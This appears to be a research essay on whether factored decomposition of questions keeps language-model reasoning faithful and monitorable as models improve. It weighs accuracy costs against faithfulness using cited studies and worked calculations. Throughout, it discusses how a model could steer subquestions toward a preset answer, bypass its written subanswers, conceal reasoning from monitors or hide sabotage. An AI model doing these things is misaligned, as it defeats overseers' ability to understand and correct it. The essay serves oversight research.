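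OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI has seen no evidence of Astra hiding reasoning in seemingly unrelated text, and suggests that the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Following a hint takes little reasoning, however, so the risk may still apply to hints.

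This comparison also covers only one pair of models, which may differ in design as well as capability. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, though the safety experts it spoke to worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further.

### Why the results differ

According to Xin's summary, *MonitorBench* (Wang et al., 2026) also found that more capable models tend to be less monitorable. This seems to conflict with Young's data, where more accurate models disclosed more, and with Hase and Potts's finding that the smallest and largest Qwen3 models scored the same.

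The studies conflict partly because they measured different things. Young counted how often models admitted that a hint had changed their answer but, unlike Hase and Potts, didn't penalise false admissions. Neither study told the models to hide anything, but most of OpenAI's tests did. A more capable model could disclose hints more often in ordinary use and also be better at hiding them when it has a reason to.

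Separate contexts would help mainly in ordinary use, since they can't remove a tendency the model learned in training and carries into every context. Falling monitorability in adversarial tests is therefore a weaker argument for decomposition than it seems.

Even the benefit in ordinary use is uncertain for current models. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not test a reasoning model. Young, Hase and Potts, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues all tested ordinary chains of thought, and it isn't clear that anyone has repeated the hint test on factored decomposition with a reasoning model. Such a model might be less influenced by the hint during recomposition, or it might use its longer reasoning to justify the hinted answer.

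## Does answering subquestions separately force the final answer to depend on them?

Separate contexts should keep working on more capable models, because even a very capable model can't use text that isn't in its context. For example, when a model is asked in a separate context when The Shins formed, a user's remark that the answer to the original question is no can't directly affect its recall.

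Call the hint h, a subquestion s and its subanswer a. In a fresh context, the hint can reach the subanswer only through the subquestion, h → s → a. A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, then gives

I(h; a) ≤ I(h; s).

So the subanswer can't contain more information about the hint than the subquestion does. If the hint didn't affect how the model wrote the subquestion, the subanswer contains no information about it.

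Separate contexts also stop information from passing between steps without appearing in the text. When a model writes a chain of reasoning in one context, the computation for each new token can use internal results from earlier tokens. Only text passes from one separate context to another. If more capable models do more of their reasoning internally, separate contexts block more of this hidden transfer, and decomposition becomes more valuable.

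However, the inequality applies only to the subanswers. The 2023 model still had access to the whole prompt when it wrote the subquestions and when it chose the final answer, so it could bypass the subanswers at either stage. A subquestion could also reveal the original question, and a subanswer could leave out most of the reasoning that produced it.

### Choosing the subquestions

A model that sees the user's remark can word the subquestions to favour an answer. It could ask when the current line-up of The Shins formed, which might be later than 2004. The subanswer could be true and the comparison with Paramore valid. The final answer would depend entirely on the subanswers, so a test that corrupts them would show strong reliance, even though the user's remark had determined the result.

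The model can also leave out relevant facts. In *Selection-Inference*, Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022) had models answer questions from a supplied list of facts. To find the colour of Greg, who is a lion, the model selects the facts that Brian is a lion and that Brian is white, infers that lions are often white, and concludes that Greg is white. The researchers point out that if the list also included a green lion, a reader could see which lion the model had used and decide whether to trust the answer. This helps only if the reader also checks the facts the model didn't select. Even then, the written steps don't explain why the model chose the white lion.

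A more capable model could be better at steering its subquestions toward an answer it has already chosen. The same model writes and answers the subquestions, so if it already knows when both bands formed, it can predict the subanswers and word the subquestions accordingly. Creswell and colleagues found that models had more trouble selecting the right facts when problems needed more steps, and they attribute the difficulty of early selections to the planning required. Better planning should improve a model's subquestions, but it could also make this steering more effective.

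It isn't clear how often this happened in 2023. Factored decomposition still lost some accuracy when a user suggested a wrong answer, and that loss could have come from the wording of the subquestions, from recomposition, or from both. Removing the suggestion from only one of those stages would help separate the two causes.

### Subquestions that give away the original

The 2023 model often wrote subquestions about a single answer option, and these reveal part of the original question. A capable model may be able to guess the rest. For example, if asked whether The Shins formed before 2004, it could guess that someone wants to compare them with a band that formed that year.

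A model that is given the conclusion in advance can reach it without valid reasoning. In *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, Creswell and Shanahan (2022) tested EntailmentWriter, an earlier system that writes a proof with the statement to be proved in view. On logic problems, its last inference often helped to answer the question but didn't follow from the facts it had just selected. Creswell and Shanahan call this cheating, and they withheld the question from the inference step in their own system to prevent it.

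Guessing the original question from a subquestion matters less for hints than for answers the model already favours. It doesn't tell the model what the user thinks, unless the subquestion includes that too. But if the model already prefers an answer, recognising the question may be enough to bias its response to the subquestion.

### Answering from the original question

The model can bypass the subanswers most directly when it gives its final answer. The recomposition prompt that Radhakrishnan and colleagues used repeats the original question and its options above the subanswers, so the model can answer without using the subanswers.

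An illustration with assumed numbers shows how much this could matter. Let g be the probability that the model answers from the question alone. Suppose that when it does use the subanswers, corrupting one of them changes the final answer with probability 0.7. Then

share of answers changed = 0.7 × (1 − g).

At g = 0.5, corrupting a subanswer changes the final answer 35% of the time, compared with 7% at g = 0.9. The rate measured in 2023 was 33.6%, which would correspond to g = 0.52. That isn't an estimate of g, because the 0.7 used in the calculation is a guess and the model may have noticed and corrected some of the mistakes.

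Greater capability could raise g, because a better model can answer more questions directly. Decomposition would then become less informative for the same reason that ordinary chains of thought do, and answering the subquestions in separate contexts would not prevent this.

But a model that can bypass its subanswers won't necessarily do so. We can write g = c × u, where c is the probability that the model could answer from the question alone and u is the probability that it does so when it could. The next table uses the same assumed 0.7 and gives the percentage of answers that change.

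| | u = 0.1 | u = 0.5 | u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.5 | 66.5 | 52.5 | 35 |
| c = 0.9 | 63.7 | 38.5 | 7 |

A large rise in capability removes most of the dependence on subanswers if u is close to 1, but has little effect if u is small. So the argument that decomposition will fail on stronger models requires an assumption about u, and there is little evidence about its value. In Xin's box task u was close to zero, since the 14B model nearly always followed the edited state, even on the short problems that it could often solve directly. The three Claude models that hardly reacted to a false statement in their decomposed reasoning may have had a much higher u or corrected the statement without saying so.

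Training could raise or lower u. A model rewarded for correct final answers gets more reward if it overrules subanswers it detects are wrong. The 2023 recomposition prompt instead instructs the model to defer to the subanswers. An overseer who wants the final answer to depend on the subanswers has to accept that a wrong subanswer will often produce a wrong final answer.

The bypass is also hard to notice in ordinary use, because both routes give the same answer except in the cases an overseer most needs to understand, when one of them goes wrong.

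### Hiding the question from the last step

One solution is to leave the original question out of recomposition. The last step would then need other information about how to use the subanswers. For example, knowing only that The Shins formed in 1996 and Paramore in 2004 isn't enough to choose between "yes" and "no", the only options in two of the four question sets in the 2023 experiment.

Selection-Inference avoids the problem by having no recomposition. It repeats two stages:

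1. Selection. The model sees the question and the supplied facts, and picks the facts needed for one step.
2. Inference. The model sees only those facts, with no question, and writes a new fact that follows from them. The new fact joins the list.

After a fixed number of rounds, the last inference is the answer. Creswell and colleagues found that the model often made up facts when it could write its selections freely, so they had it score the existing facts and selected the highest-scoring one.

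On ten logic tasks, a 7B model got 58.8% right this way, compared with 41.3% using a chain of thought and 2.9% answering directly. A 280B model got 44.0% with a chain of thought. Restricting the information available to each step therefore raised accuracy, although these models were very weak by current standards. The tasks also suited the method because, unlike most real questions, each one had a definite answer and came with all the facts needed to find it.

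Creswell and Shanahan replaced the fixed number of rounds with a final stage. The model first sees the question and the latest inference, and judges whether it can now answer. If so, it gets a second prompt containing only the inference and the options, and picks the option that matches the inference most closely. In one example, the final inference is that more runways usually mean less congestion, and the matching option is to increase the number of runways.

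To test whether the system could bypass its reasoning, the experiment gave it facts from a different problem. A system that depends on its reasoning should then fail. The table gives the percentage of science questions answered correctly.

| Method | Right facts | Facts from another problem |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-Inference with the two-part final stage | 72.4 | 9.4 |
| Model trained to write a proof and then an answer | 64.6 | 30.0 |
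| EntailmentWriter, trained to add an answer | 50.0 | 23.0 |

Guessing among four options would get 25%, so the other two methods may have done little more than guess, even though the difference looks large. The restricted system scored below chance because it could answer "Unknown".

A second test on true/false logic problems is more convincing. The researchers kept the rules but removed the facts that the rules apply to. The model trained to write a proof and then an answer lost only 4.3 points, which suggests that the facts had hardly affected its answers. The restricted system lost 48.8 points and declined to answer 69.7% of the problems. It answered nearly all the rest correctly, so some answers may have been predictable from the rules alone.

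Hiding the question appears to have lowered accuracy. Even when the researchers supplied a correct proof, the two-part stage answered only 88.8% of the science questions correctly. On the logic problems, where the final stage does see the question, the system got essentially all of them right, though those problems differ in other ways too. The system also had to be trained on worked proofs and, again, given the relevant facts.

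The protection may be weaker on more capable models. In the runway example, the other options are giving feedback to pilots, giving information to passengers and increasing the number of aircraft. A strong model might guess from these that the question is about congestion and choose the runways without using the inference. The experiments used only 7B models.

### Letting a program produce the answer

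*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) goes further by computing the final answer with a program instead of the language model. In one example, the question is whether a pear would sink in water. The model writes two subquestions and answers them, giving densities of about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre for a pear and 1 for water. It then writes both numbers in Datalog, a logic programming language, with a rule that the answer is yes only if the pear is denser. An interpreter runs this code and returns "no". The interpreter can only apply the rule to the numbers, so g is zero.

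Using a program to calculate the answer prevents a kind of failure that the researchers found in ordinary chains of thought. In one problem, John has 13 Lego sets, sells some at $15 each, buys eight video games at $20 each, and has $5 left. The question is how many sets he still has. The model's chain concludes that he must have had $200, then gives the answer as 0, which doesn't follow from anything in the chain. A program would have to calculate the answer, for example as 13 − (8 × 20 + 5) / 15 = 2, and a reader could check the formula.

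In the February 2023 version of the paper, the method was more accurate than ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten question sets. The average gain was 4.4 points on mathematical word problems, 1.9 on planning, 4.0 on questions that combine several facts and 18.1 on logical inference. People can express these tasks as programs, but that would be much harder for a question such as whether an apology was sincere.

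Executing the steps guarantees that the answer follows from them, but not that the model chose them for the stated reasons. If a user had suggested that pears sink, the model could write a density of 1.2, and the interpreter would correctly compute "yes" from it. A reader could catch the error by looking up the density of a pear, but couldn't tell from the program why the model made it. The model writes its facts while it can see the original question, so this method loses the protection that separate contexts give.

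A capable model could also work out the answer silently and then write a program that produces it. The tests of reliance can't detect this, because changing a number the calculation uses will change the result regardless of why the model chose that number. The design prevents the model from bypassing the steps at the end, so it yields a near-perfect score even if the model chose those steps to reach an answer it had already settled on.

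In their main experiments, Lyu and colleagues did not require a program's plain-language comments to match its code, so someone who reads only the comments may be reading an explanation that had no effect on the answer.

The model's translation of the question into code can also be wrong. In *Logic-LM*, a similar system from 2023, a model translates a logic problem for a solver, and the paper's guarantee of faithful reasoning holds only if the translation is correct. If it is wrong, the answer still follows from the code, but the code describes a different problem. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) still lists translation errors as a difficulty, along with questions that have no unique answer, and loosens the logical rules to handle such cases. That may extend the method to more questions, but the strict guarantee no longer covers them.

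One could combine an interpreter with separate contexts. For the question about the bands, the model would first write two subquestions and a rule that the answer is yes if the first year is earlier than the second. It would then answer each subquestion in a separate context, and the interpreter would compare the two years. The user's remark could then affect only the subquestions and the rule, which are short enough to read. This would still work only for questions whose answers a fixed rule can determine.

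### Unwritten reasoning inside a subanswer

Even when the final answer depends completely on the subanswers, the model may do much of the reasoning for each subanswer without writing it down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the opaque serial depth of the Gemma 3 models, including 4,490 operations for the 1B model and 11,662 for the 27B model. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. The models may use much less depth than their designs allow.

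Separate contexts stop this depth from adding up if only text passes between them, because each context has to start from what the previous ones wrote. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that if the contexts shared a memory that people couldn't read, it could contain the results of any amount of unwritten computation, so the depth would have no limit.

Subanswers that rely on a lot of unwritten work also take a lot of computation to check. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that when work that must be done in sequence is left out between two written steps, no shallow automatic grader can check the step without redoing that work. This gives an overseer a reason to prefer small subquestions, which need less unwritten work. However, the written reasoning inside a small subanswer may give the overseer little information, because the model may not need that reasoning to answer.

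### How small the subquestions would have to be

Suppose that a task takes a person 40 hours and that a model has a no-CoT time horizon of 16 minutes, which is within the likely range for GPT-6 Astra. Keeping every piece within that length requires at least

(40 × 60) / 16 = 150 pieces.

A real decomposition would probably need more pieces than this illustration, because some would overlap and others would be needed to combine results.

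The 16 minutes is also a 50% horizon, meaning the model succeeds on about half of tasks that take a person that long. If each of the 150 pieces took a person 16 minutes and the model answered them all directly, about 75 of the subanswers would be wrong. To have an even chance of getting all 150 right, the model would need to be about 99.5% reliable on each one, if its errors were independent.

Smaller pieces don't solve this. At Astra's 80% horizon of about 1.5 minutes, the task needs 1,600 pieces, and about 320 of them would be wrong. The number of pieces grows more than tenfold, while the error rate falls only from 50% to 20%. Models can do better by writing out their reasoning within each subanswer, but then the overseer has to trust that reasoning.

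The type of task matters even more. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the median horizon across its 16 usable benchmarks at only 2 to 3 minutes. The table applies several of the paper's figures to the same 40 hours.

| Longest piece | Basis | Fewest pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | Arithmetic grid puzzles | 9,600 |
| 1.5 minutes | Overall 80% horizon | 1,600 |
| 2.5 minutes | Middle of the range for the median benchmark | 960 |
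| 16 minutes | Assumed 50% horizon | 150 |
| 2.6 hours | Spotting sabotage in a record of actions | 16 |

A real 40-hour task would mix many kinds of work, so a single piece length would be too long for some parts and needlessly short for others. The horizons also come from self-contained questions, but a piece of a larger task may depend on a lot of earlier work that the subquestion has to describe.

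Whether better models make decomposition more useful here depends partly on what developers do with the longer horizon. They could keep the pieces small and gain reliability. At GPT-5.5's horizon of 3 minutes, the 40-hour task needs 800 pieces, and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. Astra has about a 73% chance on a 3-minute piece, according to the curve fitted with the imaginary long benchmarks included. Developers could instead let the pieces grow to 16 minutes, which would save a lot of computation but give an overseer only about 150 subanswers to read instead of 800.

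## Does the accuracy cost of decomposition shrink or grow as models improve?

When a task needs 150 subanswers, even a small error rate on each is likely to spoil the result. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a model splits an ordinary question into four or five subquestions, which is one reason decomposition lowers accuracy. The other is that a model answering a subquestion in a separate context may lack information it needs.

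Better models should make fewer mistakes, but they can't use information they never receive. The argument that decomposition is becoming less viable rests mostly on the accuracy lost to this missing information, and on ordinary reasoning continuing to improve.

### Errors that multiply and information that gets lost

Suppose a final answer needs four subanswers, the model gets each one right with probability r, and its errors are independent. The chance that all four are right is r⁴, which is about 81% at r = 0.95 and 96% at r = 0.99. Cutting the error rate on each subquestion from 5% to 1% therefore cuts the loss in accuracy from about 19 points to 4.

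The accuracy loss is smaller if the model overrules some wrong subanswers, but it then relies less on the subanswers. Errors can also build up in an ordinary chain of thought, but there the model can still see the question and may notice when a step conflicts with it.

Larger models do seem to reduce this part of the accuracy loss. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) paired Qwen2.5 models of three sizes (1.5B, 7B and 14B) in all nine combinations, with one model splitting up the task and the other carrying out the subtasks. Using a larger model to carry out the subtasks improved performance far more than using a larger model to split up the task.

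Decomposition can also reduce accuracy when subquestions omit useful context, and this loss won't necessarily shrink as models improve. The data-processing inequality limits how much a subanswer can reveal about that context, just as it does for a misleading hint. If a subquestion asks for the dog's name but leaves out the story about the dog, no model can recover the name from the subquestion alone. A better model may reduce the loss by writing more complete subquestions or guessing well at what is missing.

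The accuracy cost also depends on how well the same model does without decomposition. Let M be the accuracy of the best ordinary method, and let λ be the share of questions on which separate contexts lose something essential. Then, roughly,

accuracy cost = M − (1 − λ)r⁴.

The next table assumes that λ stays at 10% while r rises from 0.95 to 0.99. The accuracy of decomposition then rises from 73.3% to 86.5% in both rows, which differ only in the ordinary method's starting accuracy.

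| Ordinary method (%) | Decomposition (%) | Accuracy cost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 → 95 | 73.3 → 86.5 | 16.7 → 8.5 |
| 78 → 95 | 73.3 → 86.5 | 4.7 → 8.5 |

The same improvement in decomposition halves the accuracy loss in one case and nearly doubles it in the other. As M and r both approach 100%, the loss approaches λ. So in the long run, the loss depends mostly on whether better models lose less information between contexts.

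There may also be a limit to how finely a question is worth splitting, even if no context is lost. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) treats each step as a choice among m options and argues that the error grows in proportion to m^(2/d), where d is the number of dimensions the model needs to represent the text. Choosing directly among N answers gives an error proportional to N^(2/d). Reaching the same answer in n equal steps, where mⁿ = N, gives an error proportional to at most n × m^(2/d).

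With d = 3, which they use for illustration, the relative errors are:

| Possible answers | Steps | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 choice among 64 | 16.0 |
| 64 | 3 choices among 4 | 7.6 |
| 64 | 6 choices among 2 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 1 choice among 4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 choices among 2 | 3.2 |

Splitting the large problem helps, but six steps are worse than three, and the small problem is better left unsplit. More training data multiplies every entry by the same factor, so in this theory better training narrows the gap between methods without changing which is best. The figures for several steps are upper bounds, so they don't prove that splitting hurts on small problems. The theory also describes steps in one context, where each step has access to the previous ones.

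### Separate calls with and without the original problem

*The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of lost information. It tested 21 open-weight models, with 1 to 24 billion parameters, on 200 problems each from GSM-Hard (school word problems rewritten to be harder) and MATH-500 (a wider range of mathematics problems).

Their main pipeline makes four separate calls to the same model. The first call lists the quantities in the problem and what it asks for, the second sets up the expressions to compute, and the rest solve them and give the answer. They compared two versions:

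- In the strict version, each call after the first sees only the output of the previous call.
- In the re-grounded version, each of those calls also sees the original problem.

Both conditions use the same instructions for each call and the same limit on output length, so the difference in accuracy, which Bu and colleagues call the decomposition tax, is the accuracy lost by hiding the problem. They also had each model solve the problems in a single call with an ordinary chain of thought.

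The largest tax was 40.5 points, for Google's Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500. The model got 55.5% right in the re-grounded version but 15.0% in the strict version. In a single call, it got 79.5%. Of the 20 models that ran the main pipeline on each set, 17 had a tax clearly above zero on MATH-500 and 16 on GSM-Hard.

A longer prompt alone doesn't explain the improvement. On GSM-Hard, Bu and colleagues replaced nearly all the words of the repeated problem with blanks. This kept at least 60% of the extra tokens, but accuracy didn't rise on any of the three models they tried. Showing half of the problem didn't help much either, and showing three-quarters recovered only 15% to 40% of the loss.

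Much of the loss came from information that the first call left out. It had to list "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked". In the problem about John's Lego sets, such a list might contain 13, 15, 8, 20 and 5 without recording that the $5 was left over after he bought the games. In a three-call version of the pipeline, also asking for the relationships between the quantities cut Gemma 3 12B's tax from 36.5 points to 7.0. The same change lowered the tax for all nine models that Bu and colleagues tested this way on MATH-500.

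Re-grounding didn't make separate calls as accurate as a single call. When a single call beat the strict version by more than five points, re-grounding recovered a median of 63% of the gap. With the main pipeline, the re-grounded version averaged 12 points below a single call and beat it in only 17 of 104 comparisons.

These figures are a poor guide to how much factored decomposition reduces accuracy as Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested it. Their recomposition step receives the original question, which already provides some of the re-grounding. It also receives every subanswer, whereas the strict pipeline passes on only the most recent output. These differences may partly explain why factored decomposition lowered accuracy by only about four points in 2023, though the questions were also very different.

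Mathematics may be an especially bad case, because one missing relationship can make a problem unsolvable. On LastLetter, a task outside mathematics, the accuracy loss was smaller in all four comparisons that Bu and colleagues could make, but these covered only two models. In one comparison, the loss was 7.5 points on LastLetter and 27.0 points in mathematics.

### Do newer models lose less?

Bu and colleagues tested three newer models, and all three still lost accuracy when the problem was hidden. Their MATH-500 results separate the accuracy lost by hiding the problem from the loss that remains when every call can see it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, then the two losses in percentage points.

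| Model | Single call | Re-grounded | Strict | Lost by hiding the problem | Lost even when it is visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 79.5 | 55.5 | 15.0 | 40.5 | 24.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 86.5 | 82.0 | 45.0 | 37.0 | 4.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.5 | 78.0 | 55.5 | 22.5 | 3.5 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 71.0 | 65.5 | 55.5 | 10.0 | 5.5 |

The two Gemma models are the most useful comparison because they come from successive generations and are the same size. The accuracy loss with the problem visible fell from 24.0 points to 4.5, while the loss from hiding it fell only from 40.5 to 37.0. With 200 problems, the margin of error on each loss is about 5.5 points, so the second drop may be noise. This is the pattern to expect if better models make fewer mistakes at each step but still can't use information they don't have.

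However, this comparison covers only one pair of models, and Gemma 3 12B lost the most accuracy from decomposition of any model in the main tests, so its successor was likely to look better. The loss with the problem visible also has causes other than accumulated errors. For example, one of the decomposed calls had to output only expressions, while the single call could reason freely.

The wider comparisons are less clear. The three newer models had an average tax of 23.2 points, compared with 33.8 for three older models that Bu and colleagues had chosen in advance. But a larger group of ten older models averaged 27, so the improvement over that group was much smaller. Across 18 models, those that did better in the strict version had a lower tax (rank correlation −0.60). Some of this correlation is automatic, because the tax is the re-grounded accuracy minus the strict accuracy.

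The source of the loss may also be changing. In a separate experiment on MATH-500, Bu and colleagues varied how much the first call passed on and whether the next call could reason step by step. For older models, the amount passed on mattered more on average (12.4 points, against 7.0 for step-by-step reasoning). For Gemma 4 12B, it hardly mattered (1.3 points), but letting the next call reason reduced the tax by 14.3 points. A better model may need less instruction about what to pass on but still lose a lot of accuracy when the next call can't reason step by step to work out what is missing.

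### The context that restores accuracy can also restore bias

Re-grounding gives each call the original problem, along with any opinion about the answer that the user included in the prompt. A main reason for separating the contexts was to keep such influences out. In 2023, the format that kept everything in one context lost almost no accuracy, but a user's suggestion swayed its answers more than those of any other format.

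Bu and colleagues did not include misleading hints or test faithfulness, so nobody knows how much bias would return if the context were restored. Several methods would restore only part of the context, but each has a drawback.

One way to recover accuracy is to show the original problem to a single call. Bu and colleagues found that this works best just after the step that loses information. In one version of the pipeline with Gemma 3 12B, showing the problem only to the call after that step recovered 23.5 points of accuracy, compared with 25.0 for showing it to every call. Showing it only to the call before that step lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. But the call that benefits most from seeing the problem is then also the most exposed to a hint. Hiding the question from recomposition would make it harder for the model to bypass its subanswers, but it would lower accuracy, since recomposition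 also comes after information has been lost.

Another is to make the messages more complete, as the instruction to keep relationships does. An overseer can check these messages for the user's opinion. However, a model that has seen the opinion still writes the first message, and a more complete message leaves more room for the opinion to influence it.

A third option is to delete the opinion from the problem before showing it again. That works for an obvious remark, but it requires knowing which parts of a prompt are misleading, which would be hard for a pattern in the worked examples or a document that is mostly right.

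### When splitting up a task improves accuracy

Decomposition raises accuracy on some tasks. Automated fact-checking systems often split a text into subclaims, search for evidence on each, have a model check them separately, and combine the scores. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compared this method with checking the whole text at once, using three ways of splitting and several checking models. The table gives balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 50%.

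| Checker | Texts | Whole text | Best split | Worst split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | Wikipedia claims | 54.8 | 56.9 | 52.2 |
| MiniCheck | Wikipedia claims | 80.0 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| MiniCheck | ChatGPT responses | 56.8 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | ChatGPT responses | 65.3 | 67.3 | 57.9 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting claims tends to help weaker checkers and hurt stronger ones. They argue that simpler claims are easier to check, but each extra subclaim adds noise from bad splits and irrelevant evidence. A strong checker gains little from simpler claims, so the noise outweighs the gain.

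The MiniCheck results suggest that the effect of splitting depends on how strong the model is relative to the task. The same model lost accuracy from splitting on claims it could already check well and gained a little on responses that were hard for it. GPT-4o-mini's results are less clear. It gained two points from the split that produced about five subclaims per response and lost more than seven from the one that produced nearly nine, but all three splits lowered its F1 score.

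Earlier results also favour checking the whole text when the model is strong. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced that checker, found that splitting claims had almost no effect on GPT-4's accuracy but made checking two to four times as expensive.

Many of the bad splits that Hu and colleagues found had lost context. Some left out causes or comparisons, and others were too vague to check. For instance, one method took a passage about a Russian fighter jet and produced the subclaim "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which doesn't say what it is a factor in. When a model reviewed and revised the worst split for GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on the ChatGPT responses rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the result for the whole text. Writing better subclaims can therefore recover some of the lost information.

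*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting a claim into subclaims improved performance only when each subclaim came with evidence specific to it. When the evidence for the whole claim was repeated for every subclaim, splitting sometimes made results worse.

### Cheap models that match expensive ones

Two systems from October 2026 use decomposition to bring cheap models' results close to those of expensive models. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) checks peer reviews of scientific papers for factual errors. GPT-5.5 reads only the reviewer's comment and rewrites it as explicit premises. Jev, a cheap model that outputs only probabilities, then checks each premise against the whole paper. The system gives each comment the credibility of its least credible premise.

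They measure how often a system scores a mistaken comment lower than a correct one, so guessing scores 50. On reviews of language-processing papers, Jev scored 49.9 on whole comments, while PremiseCheck scored 63.0. GPT-5.5 scored 63.2 when it read the comment and the paper together, at about twice the cost. PremiseCheck was also close to GPT-5.5 or slightly ahead of it in machine learning and the natural sciences.

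This arrangement avoids most of the information loss that Bu and colleagues measured, because the model that checks each premise has the entire paper. Factored decomposition is almost the reverse, since the model that answers the subquestions is given very little of the information available to the model that writes them.

In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 turn written policies into programs. Each program asks a small model a series of narrow questions, such as whether a customer has repeated a request, and ordinary code combines the answers into a verdict. They tested this on four tasks with three models of increasing strength. With optimised prompts but no decomposition, the models averaged 63%, 75% and 89%.

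Average accuracy rose by 26 points from the weakest model to the strongest without decomposition, but by only 9 points with it, so the advantage of decomposition fell from about 20 points to about 3. The weakest model already averaged 83% with SCOPE, which left less room for improvement. On one task, the search for the best program with the strongest model ended with a single question, which means no decomposition.

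That advantage might also be smaller against the best ordinary method. The small models had to answer without written reasoning, with or without decomposition, so the comparison is mostly with direct answers. In 2023, factored decomposition also did slightly better than direct answers but worse than chain of thought. Mazza and Levi tested two expensive reasoning models, but only without decomposition. Those models averaged 87% and 89%, compared with 86% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with decomposition and no written reasoning.

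*Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) reports an even flatter pattern. On four decomposed tasks, scores hardly changed between a model with 0.5 billion parameters and Anthropic's largest models. On the one task the method could not decompose, naming an unlabelled shape, scores rose from 67% to 100%. The published scores on that task are all multiples of one ninth, so it may have had only nine items. Flat scores benefit anyone using a small model, but if decomposed performance stops improving below 100% while ordinary performance continues to rise, the accuracy cost for a strong model will grow.

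*Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (Steele and Katz, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that splitting up the work helps only once a model is fairly capable. Steele and Katz divided the work on a puzzle among three copies of a model: one extracted facts from documents, one proposed how to combine them, and one produced guesses. The figures below are the percentages solved among puzzles that required combining facts from different places, with 15 attempts per condition.

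| Model | One copy | Three copies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 33.3 | 80.0 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 40.0 | 53.3 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2 16B | 0.0 | 26.7 |

Steele and Katz report statistically significant gains only for LLaMA-3 and Mixtral, the two stronger models, and infer that dividing the work amplifies existing ability. The data don't support this well. DeepSeek-V2, the weakest model, gained twice as many points as Mixtral. Mixtral went from solving 6 of 15 puzzles to solving 8, which gives p ≈ 0.7 on the test they name. Their published p-value of 0.014 matches a comparison with a simple rule-based program that solved 1 of 15.

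The idea is still plausible, because a model must be able to write usable subquestions and combine the answers. Decomposition may help most at intermediate ability, when a model can manage the pieces but not yet the whole task. That would fit the other results. If so, more capable models would eventually stop benefiting on a given task, but they might still benefit on harder tasks, which are the ones developers will want them to do.

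### Who would accept lower accuracy?

None of these studies tested faithfulness. Mazza and Levi come closest, since code produces each verdict from recorded answers and a reader can trace which answers led to it. But the small models return only a label for each question, so the reader can't see why they chose it. On the task where stability was measured, 5% to 7% of the decomposed verdicts changed at least once over five runs, compared with 26% and 37% for the two reasoning models. This stability doesn't establish faithfulness, because a verdict can be wrong for the same undisclosed reason in every run.

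If decomposition does make reasoning more faithful but less accurate, its value depends on whether anyone will accept the lower accuracy. In 2023, a critic objected to choosing smaller models on the grounds that nearly everyone will use the best-performing one. The same objection could apply to a safer method that gives worse answers.

The researchers suggested that a safety researcher at a leading AI company might accept the trade, because they might care more about a model's safety than about getting the best possible answers from it. They also suggested that if faithful methods had significant drawbacks, developers could reserve them for settings where a misaligned model would be catastrophic, such as using AI systems to do alignment research.

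A rough calculation shows what such a user would have to believe. Suppose that decomposition costs 4.2 points of accuracy, that one answer in 1,000 conceals a serious problem, and that decomposition raises the chance of catching it by 30 percentage points. It is then worth using if a missed problem does more than

0.042 / (0.001 × 0.3) = 140

times as much harm as an ordinary wrong answer. That seems easy to satisfy if the problem is sabotage of safety research, and hard if it is a biased restaurant recommendation. The 30 points are an assumption, however, and the calculation is very sensitive to them. If decomposition helps an overseer catch only one more problem in a hundred, the threshold rises to 4,200.

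Accuracy still matters when the stakes are high. A wrong answer in safety research may lead people to trust a dangerous model, so higher stakes can increase the harm from ordinary errors as well as concealed ones. Research tasks also take many steps, and losing a few points of accuracy at each step could make the final result useless.

PremiseCheck and SCOPE suggest that some developers may adopt decomposition because it lets them use cheaper models, even if they don't care about faithfulness. They would then get visible subanswers at no extra cost. This makes the critic's prediction less bleak for routine checks with clear rules. It doesn't help much with the most capable models on open-ended work, where the critic expected deception to be most dangerous and developers have the most accuracy to lose.

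## Which measurements across model sizes would settle the question?

Researchers would need to measure the accuracy loss from factored decomposition and its faithfulness gain over CoT on the same questions, for models of increasing capability. The only study to measure both, from 2023, used a single model. It found an accuracy loss of 4.2 points and a faithfulness gain of 24.0 points on the inserted-mistake test.

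| | Decomposition becomes more useful | Decomposition becomes less viable |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness gain | Holds or rises, because models ignore more of an ordinary chain but still use subanswers | Falls, because models answer from the question at recomposition |
| Accuracy cost | Holds or falls, because models make fewer mistakes in subanswers | Rises, because ordinary reasoning improves and separate contexts still lose information |
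| Refuted if | The gain falls towards zero | The gain holds and the cost doesn't rise |

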